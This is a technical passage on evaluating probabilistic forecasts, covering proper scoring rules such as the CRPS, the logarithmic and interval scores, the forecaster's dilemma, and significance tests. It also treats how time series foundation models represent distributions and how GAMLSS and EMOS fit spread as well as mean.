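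The CRPS is twice the average cost to a large group of shops that use $F$ to decide how much stock to order. Each shop's unit costs for being short and being over add up to 1, and the cost of being short is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the group. Each shop orders the quantile of $F$ that minimizes its expected cost under $F$.

For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1 - \alpha$, the interval score is

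$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l, u; y) = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y < l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y > u\} .$$

The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval ($\alpha = 0.1$), the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer endpoint. The score is proper because it equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the quantile scores of the two endpoints. Integrating over intervals of every size gives the CRPS, as $\tfrac12 \int_0^1 \alpha\,\mathrm{IS}_\alpha\,d\alpha$.

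### Measures that forecasters can game

A forecaster who knows nothing about the outcome can get 90% coverage by issuing an interval from minus infinity to infinity nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time. A score based only on width is even easier to game, because the forecaster can always issue an interval of zero width.

Choosing the narrowest intervals among those with correct coverage can also go wrong. Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making a 95% interval, using 100,000 simulated forecasts of a series whose next value is normal with mean $X_t/2$ and standard deviation $|1 + X_t/2|$, where $X_t$ is the current value.

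| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given the current value | 95.0% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Quantiles of the long-run distribution | 95.1% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average with 95% coverage | 95.0% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest intervals save width by shrinking to a single point in the hardest cases, where the standard deviation is above 7.36. Those are the cases where a user most needs a warning. The interval score still ranks the true quantiles first, because its penalty for a miss grows with the outcome's distance from the interval.

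Squared error has a different flaw, which is that a forecaster who misreports the spread but not the mean gets the same score. It belongs to the energy scores, a family that replaces the distances in the second CRPS formula with their powers $|X - y|^\beta$ and $|X - X'|^\beta$. These scores are strictly proper for $\beta$ between 0 and 2. At $\beta = 2$, as Landsgesell and colleagues note, the formula reduces to the squared error of the mean, which is proper but not strictly proper.

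Statisticians have chosen between models by adding the predictive variance to the squared error, which makes the score depend on the forecast's spread. This sum isn't proper, because a forecaster can lower her penalty by reporting a variance of zero, whatever the true distribution.

Scoring a forecast by its density at the outcome, without taking the logarithm, rewards overconfidence. If outcomes come from $N(0,1)$, a forecaster who reports that distribution gets an average score of 0.28, while one who claims near certainty that the outcome will be 0 gets almost 0.40. Gneiting and Raftery tested this score on 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the North American Pacific Northwest. They used normal forecasts centred on the mean of a five-member ensemble, with a standard deviation $r$ times the ensemble's own. The ensemble's typical error was 1.55 times its typical spread, so $r$ should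 have been well above 1. The CRPS was best at $r = 1.62$ and the logarithmic score at $r = 2.41$. The plain density was best at $r = 0.05$, which amounts to a point forecast.

### Scores for the calm and volatile cases

If the forecast is $N(0, s^2)$ and the truth is $N(0, \sigma^2)$, the expected CRPS is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(\sigma^2 + s^2)}{\pi}} - \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}} ,$$

a special case of a formula by Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. When $s = \sigma$, it is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$. The expected logarithmic score is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2) + \sigma^2/2s^2$.

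| Forecaster | CRPS, calm | CRPS, volatile | CRPS, all | Logarithmic score, all | 90% interval score, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.564 | 1.693 | 1.128 | 1.968 | 8.25 |
| Pooled mixture | 0.631 | 1.759 | 1.195 | 2.155 | 10.53 |
| Constant-variance normal | 0.693 | 1.724 | 1.208 | 2.224 | 10.55 |

All three scores rank the ideal forecaster first, the mixture second and the constant-variance normal last. The gaps in CRPS are only 6% and 7%, but these percentages understate the differences in forecast quality. Even the ideal forecaster has an average CRPS of 1.128, because nobody can predict where in its distribution an outcome will fall. Only the excess over this minimum measures a forecaster's errors, and in real applications the minimum is unknown.

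### How the spread affects the ranking

The ideal forecaster's expected CRPS is three times as large in a volatile case as in a calm one, because the standard deviation is three times as large. Doubling the correct standard deviation adds 0.09 to the expected CRPS in a calm case and 0.27 in a volatile one, but it adds 0.32 to the expected logarithmic score in both.

This can change who wins. Suppose one forecaster uses the labels and is right about the calm cases but doubles the standard deviation in the volatile ones. A rival ignores the labels and issues $N(0, 9)$ every time, which is right for the volatile cases but three times too wide for the calm ones. The rival narrowly wins on average CRPS, with 1.262 against 1.266, but the logarithmic score strongly favours the first forecaster, with 2.127 against 2.295.

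Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if a small error, measured in proportion to the true spread, always costs the same. The logarithmic score has this property. Under the CRPS the cost grows in proportion to the standard deviation, and under squared error in proportion to its square. They suggest a scaled version of the CRPS, which in penalty form is

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F, y) = \frac{E|X - y|}{E|X - X'|} + \frac12 \log E|X - X'| .$$

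The scaled continuous ranked probability score (SCRPS) is strictly proper and locally scale invariant, and it can be computed directly from an ensemble forecast. It can't score a point forecast or an ensemble whose members all agree, because its denominator would be zero.

In one test on 500 simulated series of 600 values with changing volatility, the scaled CRPS and the logarithmic score picked the correct model over one with the wrong spread almost equally often. The ordinary CRPS did so considerably less often. All three would find the right model with enough data, but the CRPS needed more. In a model of pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out the 20 or so busiest segments cut the average CRPS by half. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) raises the same concern about extreme rainfall, where a few locations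 can dominate the average score.

Users don't always want every case to count equally. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes. A locally scale invariant score would give a person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one. A retailer who cares about total cost may likewise want the products with the largest swings in demand to count most.

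Forecasters often divide the CRPS by the score of a reference forecast, such as the long-run distribution, to put cases on a common scale. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these ratios, known as skill scores, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

The two main scores, the CRPS and the logarithmic score, also treat overconfidence differently. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1. Forecasting 3 raises the expected CRPS by 0.27, while forecasting 1/3 raises it by only 0.09. The same two forecasts raise the expected logarithmic score by 0.65 and 2.90. A forecaster unsure of the spread therefore does better to guess low under the CRPS and high under the logarithmic score. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Buchweitz and others that establishes such asymmetries for a broad family of proper scores.

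The heavy penalty for overconfidence suits users for whom a surprise would be ruinous, but it also means a few outliers can determine the result of a comparison. In the sea-level pressure study, the ensemble members sometimes agreed almost perfectly and were wrong, and Gneiting and Raftery attribute the high $r$ under the logarithmic score to these cases. Bolin and Wallin propose a robust CRPS that caps every distance at a constant. Because the cap is in absolute units, it mainly reduces the weight of cases with a large spread and does little about outliers when the spread is small.

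### Scoring only the extreme outcomes

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce a statistical problem. If forecasts are scored only after extreme outcomes, always predicting an extreme is a good strategy.

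In the simulation, each outcome comes from $N(\mu, 2/3)$, and $\mu$ varies across cases with variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$. The unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, $N(0,1)$. The extremist knows $\mu$ but adds 2.5 to it. The table gives average scores over all 10,000 cases and over only those with outcomes above 1.64, about 5% of the total.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all | Logarithmic score, all | CRPS, largest 5% | Logarithmic score, largest 5% |
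|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall and the best on the largest outcomes. Scoring only the extreme outcomes is the same as multiplying the score by a weight $w(y)$ that is 1 for those outcomes and 0 for the rest. The expected penalty is then $\int w(y)\,g(y)\,S(F, y)\,dy$, which is proportional to the expected penalty if the true density were proportional to $w(y)g(y)$. Under a proper score, the forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by issuing that density instead of $g$. In the calm-and-volatile example, an evaluator who scored only outcomes above 5 would favour a forecaster who put all the probability above 5 in every case, although such outcomes occur only 2.4% of the time.

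Selecting cases by the forecast is safe, because the forecaster issues it before anyone knows the outcome. For example, an evaluator may look only at the days when a forecaster gave a high chance of a storm. To compare several forecasters, the evaluator has to use the same days for all of them.

Evaluators can also emphasize extremes by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

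$$\int w(z)\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz .$$

The threshold-weighted CRPS uses every case, and the proof that the CRPS is proper still works at each threshold. With a weight of 1 above 1.64 and 0 below, the perfect forecaster scores 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. With this weight the score is no longer strictly proper, because two forecasts that agree above 1.64 get the same penalty. A weight that rises smoothly and never reaches zero avoids this. The censored likelihood score adapts the logarithmic score in a similar way. It uses the forecast density when the outcome is in the region of interest, and otherwise only the total probability the forecast gives to outcomes outside it.

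The perfect and unconditional forecasters are almost tied under the threshold-weighted score, which shows that concentrating on a small region can make forecasters harder to tell apart. Lerch and colleagues tested a normal distribution against a heavier-tailed Student's $t$ and found that weighted scores were generally no better at detecting the difference than ordinary ones. When one of the two forecasts is the truth, the Neyman–Pearson lemma favours the unweighted logarithmic score. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that weighted scores are still useful when only one region matters to the user, since a forecast can be good there and poor elsewhere. Unweighted scores are therefore better for finding the true distribution, while weighted scores suit an evaluator who needs only the tail and can accept a noisier comparison.

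Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to avoid the dilemma for point forecasts. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers one, using error measures that emphasize extremes but still score every case.

### Different users, different rankings

The CRPS and the logarithmic score can rank the same two imperfect forecasts differently. Diebold and colleagues prove that no score can rank imperfect forecasts in a way that suits every user.

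The proof is an example in which the true distribution is $N(0,1)$. One forecast has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the other has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Anna and Ben each choose a number $a$. Anna's loss is $(y - a)^2$, so she picks the forecast mean. Ben's loss is $(y^2 - a)^2$, so he picks the forecast average of $y^2$.

| User | Loss with the forecast of mean 0, standard deviation 2 | Loss with the forecast of mean 1, standard deviation 1 |
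|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 11 | 3 |

Anna should use the forecast with the right mean, and Ben should use the other one. (Diebold and colleagues write the wide forecast as $N(0,2)$. The 2 has to be its standard deviation, because with a variance of 2 Ben would be indifferent.)

They also prove that no forecast serves any user better than the true distribution. Each user chooses the action that minimizes expected loss under the forecast, so if the forecast is the true distribution, that action also minimizes the actual expected loss.

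This second result means that the loss a user incurs by acting on a forecast is a proper score for that forecast. One example is the shop's cost of ordering the 90% quantile. An evaluator who knows the user's costs can score forecasts with them directly. If the users are many or unknown, a strictly proper score is safer because it penalizes every error in the distribution, including those that today's users don't notice.

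The choice still involves a judgement about which errors matter most. Landsgesell and colleagues illustrate this with point forecasts of a sine curve. One is off by 0.1 everywhere, and another is exact except in a narrow range where it is off by 2. The energy score with $\beta = 0.2$ ranks the mostly exact forecast first of five. With $\beta = 2$, it ranks that forecast fourth and the one that is off by 0.1 everywhere first.

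### Splitting a score into calibration and information

An average score doesn't show why a forecaster did badly. She may have stated the wrong probabilities, or she may have had too little information. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, separate the two by comparing the forecaster's score with those of two other forecasts:

- a recalibrated version of her forecasts, which replaces each one with the distribution of the outcomes that followed it
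- the long-run distribution of all outcomes, issued in every case

The average score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the forecasts would improve the average score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the long-run distribution of outcomes. Uncertainty is the score of that long-run distribution.

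| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.067 | 1.195 | 1.128 |
| Pooled mixture | 0 | 0 | 1.195 | 1.195 |
| Constant-variance normal | 0.013 | 0 | 1.195 | 1.208 |

The constant-variance forecaster loses 0.013 because the normal shape doesn't match the pooled outcomes, and 0.067 because it doesn't use the labels. Switching to the mixture removes only the 0.013 loss.

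With real data, the recalibrated forecasts are hard to find. If no two forecasts are the same, only one outcome follows each. The recalibrated forecast then predicts that outcome with certainty and scores zero, so the forecaster's whole score counts as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by assuming that outcomes tend to be higher when one forecast puts its probability on higher values than another. This assumption lets them pool the outcomes of similar forecasts and guarantees that none of the three terms is negative.

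The same recipe works with other scores, but it can fail with the logarithmic score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) applies the recipe to solar flare forecasts, and one forecaster's average logarithmic score and miscalibration term are both infinite.

### Testing a difference between two scores

A lower average score may be luck, especially over a small number of cases. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. For each case $i$, compute the difference $d_i$ between the two forecasters' penalties. With $n$ cases, average difference $\bar d$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the differences, the test statistic is

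$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\bar d}{\hat\sigma} .$$

If the forecasters are equally good on average, $t$ roughly follows $N(0,1)$ in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The test compares the forecasters' scores on the same cases. The constant-variance forecaster scores 0.693 on calm cases and the ideal forecaster 1.693 on volatile ones, so a comparison over different cases could easily favour the wrong forecaster. Pairing also removes much of the noise, because an unusual outcome tends to raise both penalties. For these two forecasters under the logarithmic score, the average difference is 0.255 and the standard deviation of the paired differences is 0.585. The average difference therefore reaches twice its standard error after about 21 cases, whereas each forecaster would need about 110 if they faced separate sets of calm and volatile cases.

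The CRPS needs about 22 paired cases to distinguish the constant-variance forecaster from a better one, while the check of overall coverage needed about 3,500 to find anything wrong with it. The score comparison needs far fewer cases here because it uses the whole distribution in every case, but it requires a better forecaster to compare against, which the coverage check does not.

The formula for $t$ assumes that the differences are independent, but even ideal forecasts made $k$ steps ahead can have errors that depend on each other up to $k - 1$ steps apart. Lerch and colleagues describe two corrections. The first adds to the variance twice the sum of the covariances between differences up to $k - 1$ steps apart. The second includes covariances between more distant differences as the sample grows, and gives them less weight as the distance increases. The second usually gives a larger variance,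 and so a more cautious test, particularly in large samples.

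## Choosing the form of the distribution

A forecaster can write down a predictive distribution in four main ways: as the parameters of a named family, as probabilities over bins, as a grid of quantiles, or as a set of simulated outcomes.

All four are in use among time series foundation models. Developers train a foundation model once on a large and varied collection of data so that other people can apply it to new data sets without retraining. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) classifies these models by what they output.

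| Form | Output for each future step | Cumulative distribution | Training loss | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric density | Parameters of a family | From the formula, or from samples | Negative log-likelihood | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1.x, Moirai-MoE, Toto 1.0 |
| Bins | A probability for each interval | Running total of the probabilities | Cross-entropy | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS |
| Quantiles | Values at fixed probability levels | Interpolation between the levels | Quantile loss | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0, TiRex, TimesFM |
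| Samples | Simulated future paths | Share of samples at or below each value | Flow matching or diffusion | Sundial, TimeDiT |

Negative log-likelihood is the logarithmic score under another name. Flow matching and diffusion train a network to turn random noise into realistic paths.

### Parametric families

A model that uses a normal distribution outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each case, which determine every quantile and exceedance probability, however extreme. With only two numbers to estimate per case, a few hundred cases can be enough to fit the model. But the true distribution may have a different shape, and Klein warns that using one family of distributions for all cases may be too restrictive.

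The most basic error is to choose a distribution with the wrong support, the set of values to which it gives probability. Suppose a shop sells 2 units of an item per day on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation puts 16% of its probability below zero. Flexible families can have the same problem. Moirai 1.1 mixes Student's $t$, normal, log-normal and negative binomial distributions, the last of which is for counts. Yet on a data set of demand for car parts, in which 79% of the values are zero, its largest version produced negative lower quantiles for parts with low demand.

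A second error is choosing a distribution whose tails are too thin. Suppose two forecasters agree that a portfolio's daily return has mean 0 and standard deviation 2%. One issues a normal distribution and the other a Student's $t$ with 4 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom give heavier tails). The variance of this $t$ is twice its squared scale, so its scale must be $2\%/\sqrt{2} = 1.41\%$.

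| Quantile | Normal | Student's $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.29% | −3.01% |
| 1% | −4.65% | −5.30% |
| 0.1% | −6.18% | −10.14% |

A bank that wants to cover its losses on all but the worst 1% of days would set aside \$46,500 per million under the normal and \$53,000 under the $t$. At the 5% level the normal requires more than the $t$, because the $t$ has more probability near the centre as well as in the far tails. A fall of at least 10.14% happens about once in four years of trading under the $t$ and about once in 20,000 years under the normal.

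If the $t$ distribution is right, losses exceed the normal's 1% quantile on 1.5% of days rather than the expected 1%. That difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,500 independent trading days, or six years, so checking the 1% quantile alone is a slow way to tell which family is wrong.

### Mixtures

A mixture combines several distributions with weights that add up to 1, and its cumulative distribution function is the weighted sum of theirs. A mixture can have several peaks. In a mixture density network, a neural network outputs the weights and the parameters of every component for each case.

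*Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) compares a single normal output, a mixture of normals and a point forecast on financial series. The mixture had the best CRPS on stock returns and on the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. On interest rates and exchange rates, the point forecast was competitive or best. The single normal was never best, and on the VIX its CRPS was 24% worse than the baseline's.

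A mixture of normals still has thin tails far from the centre, where only its widest component matters. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas, 2026) therefore uses a mixture of ten skewed $t$ components. Each has a weight, location, scale, skewness and degrees of freedom, so each forecast consists of 50 numbers. The paper studies prices that go through bubbles, such as the price of natural gas. During a bubble the price may keep rising or collapse, so the predictive distribution has two peaks.

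The training also gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. This makes the network overstate their probability, as in the forecaster's dilemma, so the distributions are then corrected on separate data.

Complicated families can also be hard to train. The first version of Toto, a model for forecasting monitoring data and other series, used a mixture of Student's $t$ distributions. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that the mixture became numerically unstable as the model grew, and that it diverged when predictions approached zero. The new version uses quantiles instead.

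### Probabilities over bins

A model can instead divide the range of outcomes into bins and give each one a probability. Suppose demand has probability 0.1 of falling between 0 and 50, 0.4 between 50 and 100, 0.3 between 100 and 150, and 0.2 between 150 and 200. The cumulative probabilities at the upper ends of the bins are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, the cumulative distribution rises in a straight line across it, so the 90% quantile is halfway through the last bin, at 175.

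The density in a bin is its probability $p_k$ divided by its width $w_k$, so the logarithmic score is $-\log p_k + \log w_k$. The widths don't depend on the model, so training on the logarithmic score is the same as training on $-\log p_k$, the cross-entropy loss used to train language models to predict the next word.

Bins can represent almost any shape, including two peaks or a spike at zero, without assuming a family of distributions. But they need far more numbers than a normal distribution. With 100 bins, each case has 99 free probabilities, which are hard to estimate from a small data set without pretraining. If the outer bins are not open-ended, an outcome beyond them has zero probability and an infinite logarithmic score. The forecast also gives no detail within a bin, where probability is assumed to be spread evenly.

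Chronos-T5, an early version of Amazon's Chronos, sorts values into 4,096 bins and treats each bin as a token, like a word in a language model. It predicts one step at a time and feeds each sampled value back in to predict the next. Its forecasts therefore have both sampling noise and rounding error from the bins.

TabPFN, a model for tabular data, also outputs a probability for each bin. *FIRE* (2026) describes how its software finds quantiles by adding up these probabilities and interpolating between the bin edges. TabICLv2 outputs quantiles directly, according to Landsgesell and colleagues. Getting quantiles from either model instead of the default mean takes no extra computing time, as mindfulmodeler notes.

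A density is easier to compute from bin probabilities than from quantiles. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) divides each TabPFN probability by its bin's width. For TabICL, it has to interpolate the quantiles into a cumulative distribution and compute the slope numerically, so small errors in closely spaced quantiles can become large errors in the density.

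### A grid of quantiles

Most recent time series models output quantiles. Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Toto all switched to quantiles from other forms. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), The Forecasting Company's report on a model family, says that quantiles are simpler and take less computation than sampling. Quantiles also require no assumption about the family of the distribution.

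If a model estimates each quantile separately, the quantiles can cross. For example, it might put the 80% quantile of demand at 130 and the 90% quantile at 125. This is impossible, because demand can't be more likely to be at most 125 than at most 130. *Pythia* (2026) reports that when a model output nine quantiles for one German data set, 11% to 15% of its long-horizon forecasts had at least one crossing.

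Toto 2.0 sorts its quantiles before issuing them. Sorting can only help under the quantile loss, which equals $q(y - r)$ plus the amount, if any, by which the forecast $r$ exceeds the outcome $y$. Suppose the levels are $q_1 < q_2$ but the forecasts are $r_1 > r_2$. Swapping the two forecasts leaves the total excess over $y$ unchanged and lowers the total loss by

$$(q_2 - q_1)(r_1 - r_2),$$

whatever the outcome. In the example, the saving is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

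Other models make crossing impossible. The t0 models predict the lowest quantile directly and obtain each higher one by adding a positive amount. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan, Joosen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the French company Mistral that starts from the median and works outwards in the same way. In October 2026, Timestral achieved the best result yet on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks.

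A quantile grid also doesn't describe the distribution beyond its outermost quantiles. Google's TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), so the widest interval it can give directly is an 80% interval. The t0-alpha model has only five levels, also from 10% to 90%, and its software returns the 10% quantile when a user requests the 1% quantile. Across GIFT-Eval, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the value returned as the 1% quantile.

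Meyer and colleagues tested a repair that needs no retraining. It assumes an exponential tail, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls by the same factor for every extra unit. Going from the 75% quantile to the 90% quantile cuts that chance from 25% to 10%, a factor of 2.5. Going on to the 99% quantile cuts it by a further factor of 10, which takes $\log 10/\log 2.5 = 2.51$ times the distance. The 99% quantile is therefore

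$$r_{0.99} = r_{0.9} + 2.51\,(r_{0.9} - r_{0.75}).$$

With such tails at both ends, 1.6% of outcomes fell below the 1% quantile and 98.4% below the 99% quantile. But the repair fills in missing information with an assumption. For normal demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, the true 99% quantile is 170, while the formula gives 184 and the unrepaired software would return 138.

Another solution is to train on more extreme levels. Chronos-2 and Timestral both have 21 levels, from 1% to 99%, but they still don't predict the 0.1% quantile. *Aurora-X* (2026) describes a model that takes the level as an input, so it can predict any quantile. Its training has no explicit constraint against quantile crossing, and it draws levels uniformly between 0 and 1, so only about one in a hundred is below 1%.

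### Samples

Sundial and TimeDiT generate whole future paths. If demand is at most 80 in 30% of the paths, the estimated probability of that outcome is 30%. This method doesn't require choosing a distribution family, bins or quantile levels.

Samples also show how the steps of a forecast depend on each other, which separate quantiles for each step do not. If daily demand has a standard deviation of 30, the weekly total has a standard deviation of 79 when the days are independent and 210 when they are perfectly correlated. The daily quantiles are the same in both cases, so a shop that orders once a week can't work out the spread of its weekly demand from them alone. With sampled paths, it can add up the days in each path to get a distribution of weekly totals.

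Samples are noisy, particularly in the tails. With 100 samples, an event with a true probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing. If demand is normal with standard deviation 30, the smallest of 100 draws, a natural estimate of the 1% quantile, varies by about 13 units from one set of draws to the next.

In the November 2026 study, calibration measures based on the 10% to 90% quantiles stabilized at about 100 samples, and the tail analysis used 500. Sampling also takes time. Meyer and colleagues needed about two hours to draw Toto 1.0's samples on a 12-task subset of GIFT-Eval, while they calculated their exponential tails by applying a formula to five numbers.

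### Choosing a family from the data

Forecasters who fit their own model to a modest data set will often need a parametric family. They should choose it by looking at outcomes with similar predictors, or at errors divided by the predicted spread. A histogram of all outcomes can mislead, because normally distributed outcomes with different spreads look heavy-tailed when pooled.

1. Which values are possible? If the outcome can't be negative, a gamma or log-normal distribution fits better than a normal. A beta distribution suits a share between 0 and 1.
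2. Does one value, usually zero, occur often? Daily rainfall needs a probability of exactly zero and a separate distribution for the amount on wet days.
3. Are the outcomes counts? A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean. If the variance is larger, try a negative binomial, and if there are still too many zeros, a zero-inflated family, which adds an extra chance of zero.
4. Is the distribution skewed? Try a skewed family, or transform the outcome. Klein models the logarithm of the electricity price plus 101, because the prices can be negative.
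5. Are the tails heavy? Divide the distance from the median to the 99% quantile by the distance from the median to the 75% quantile. The result is 3.4 for a normal distribution and 5.1 for a $t$ with 4 degrees of freedom.
6. Is there more than one peak? Landsgesell and colleagues note that an unobserved variable may be the cause. If the forecaster can find out its value in advance, it should become a predictor. Otherwise, use a mixture.

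The zeros need their own check because distributions with the same mean and variance can give different shares of zeros. For the item that sells 2 units a day, a Poisson distribution with mean 2 has variance 2 and gives zero sales on 14% of days. A negative binomial with mean 2 and variance 4 gives zero sales on 25% of days. A zero-inflated Poisson in which one day in three is certain to have no sales and the other days follow a Poisson with mean 3 has the same mean and variance as the negative binomial, but gives zero sales on 37% of days.

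The fifth question is the hardest to answer from data, because only about five of 500 outcomes fall beyond the 99% quantile. A $t$ distribution is a reasonable precaution, since it approaches the normal as its degrees of freedom increase.

Several families may remain after these questions, and Klein points out that nobody can compare every possible model. She recommends three tools. The first is a plot of quantile residuals, which convert each outcome to the standard normal scale using the distribution predicted for it. If the family is right, the residuals should look standard normal.

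The second is an information criterion, such as Akaike's, which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. Lower values are better, so an extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worth including. In the study of wasting among children in Kano, the normal model with a changing spread had a value of 5,428, compared with 5,462 for the model with a fixed spread.

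The third tool is a proper scoring rule. Forecasters should apply it to cases they did not use for fitting, because a family with more parameters can score better on the fitting data just by fitting noise.

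## Fitting every parameter and not only the mean

After choosing a family of distributions, a forecaster still has to work out how each parameter depends on the predictors. A normal distribution needs one formula for the mean and another for the standard deviation.

### One formula per parameter

The general version goes back to the statisticians Rigby and Stasinopoulos, who in 2005 introduced generalized additive models for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS). Each parameter $\theta_k$ of the chosen family gets its own formula:

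$$\theta_k(x) = h_k\big(\eta_k(x)\big), \qquad \eta_k(x) = \beta_{k0} + \sum_j f_{kj}(x_j) .$$

The predictor function $\eta_k$ adds up the effects of the individual predictors $x_j$, and each effect $f_{kj}$ can be a straight line or a smooth curve. The sum can be any real number, so the response function $h_k$ converts it to a value the parameter can take. A mean needs no conversion, but a standard deviation has to be positive, so the usual choice for it is the exponential, $\sigma = e^{\eta}$. The inverse of $h_k$ is called the link function, which for the exponential is the logarithm.

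Let $v$ be 0 for a calm case and 1 for a volatile one. The formula $\log\sigma = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 v$ with $\gamma_0 = 0$ and $\gamma_1 = \log 3 \approx 1.10$ gives the correct standard deviations of 1 and 3. Under a logarithmic link, effects on $\sigma$ multiply, so a predictor that adds 0.1 to $\eta$ raises the standard deviation by about 11%.

Klein's model of wasting among children in Kano uses the same structure with curves. The standard deviation is

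$$\sigma = \exp\!\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{sex} + f_1(\text{age}) + \text{sex} \times f_2(\text{age})\big),$$

where $f_1$ is the age curve for one sex and $f_2$ is the amount by which the other sex's curve differs from it. The mean has a formula of the same form without the exponential.

Software fits such a model by maximizing the log-likelihood (the sum of the log densities at the outcomes) minus a penalty for curves that bend too much. The R package gamlss updates the parameters one at a time and repeats until the estimates stop changing. In the normal case, it updates the mean while holding the spread fixed, then updates the spread from the squared errors around the new mean. Klein warns that this procedure can fail to converge for complicated models, and that the resulting confidence intervals often have lower coverage than they should. Bayesian versions had accurate coverage in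 simulations. Boosting, which builds the formulas in many small steps, can handle more predictors than cases but gives no standard errors.

### Least squares as a special case

If $\sigma$ has no predictors, the model reduces to the ordinary least-squares regression described earlier, and the best $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared residual. Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, gives the counterpart for absolute error, a Laplace likelihood with constant scale.

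If the spread varies and the forecaster knows it, maximizing the likelihood minimizes $\sum_i (y_i - \mu_i)^2/\sigma_i^2$ instead. This is weighted least squares, which gives noisy cases less weight. Suppose 50 calm and 50 volatile outcomes share an unknown mean. The standard error is 0.22 for their plain average and 0.13 for their weighted average, so the plain average would need 2.8 times as much data to be as precise. Modelling the spread can improve the point forecast too, provided the model gets the spread roughly right.

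### Ensemble model output statistics

Weather forecasters have used a simple model of this kind since Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005) introduced it in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*. The University of Washington ran one weather model five times, each time with starting conditions from a different source, to forecast sea-level pressure and surface temperature in the Pacific Northwest 48 hours ahead.

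If the five runs and the outcome were draws from the same distribution, the outcome would fall between the lowest and highest run four times in six, or 66.7% of the time, by the same rank argument as for conformal intervals. It did so for only 54% of pressure observations and 29% of temperature observations, so the ensemble was far too narrow.

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) replaces the five runs $X_1, \dots, X_5$ with the normal distribution

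$$N\big(a + b_1X_1 + \dots + b_5X_5,\; c + dS^2\big),$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the five runs. The forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the forecasts and observations from the 40 most recent days for which both are available.
2. Choose the eight coefficients that give the best average score on those days.
3. Put today's five runs into the formula and issue the resulting normal distribution.
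4. Move the window forward a day and fit again.

The intercept $a$ and the weights $b$ correct bias, and the weights also give the more useful runs more influence. The coefficient $c$ sets a minimum variance, and $d$ determines how much the variance grows when the runs disagree.

On 25 May 2000 the fitted values were $c = 5.74$ and $d = 0.00$, so the standard deviation was $\sqrt{5.74} = 2.4$ millibars everywhere that day, however much the runs disagreed. At Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five runs ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, but the 66.7% interval from EMOS was only 1007.3 to 1011.9.

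Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on 39 days between April and June 2000. They compared it with a bias-corrected ensemble, in which a separate regression adjusts each run. EMOS's CRPS was 16% lower for pressure and 15% lower for temperature.

For pressure, the estimates of $d$ were mostly negligible, so little of the gain came from using the ensemble's spread, despite the method's name. As a rough guide to where the gain came from, if errors are normal with a constant standard deviation, a forecast with the right spread has an expected CRPS of 0.564 times the root mean squared error.

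| Forecast | CRPS, pressure | CRPS, temperature |
|---|---|---|
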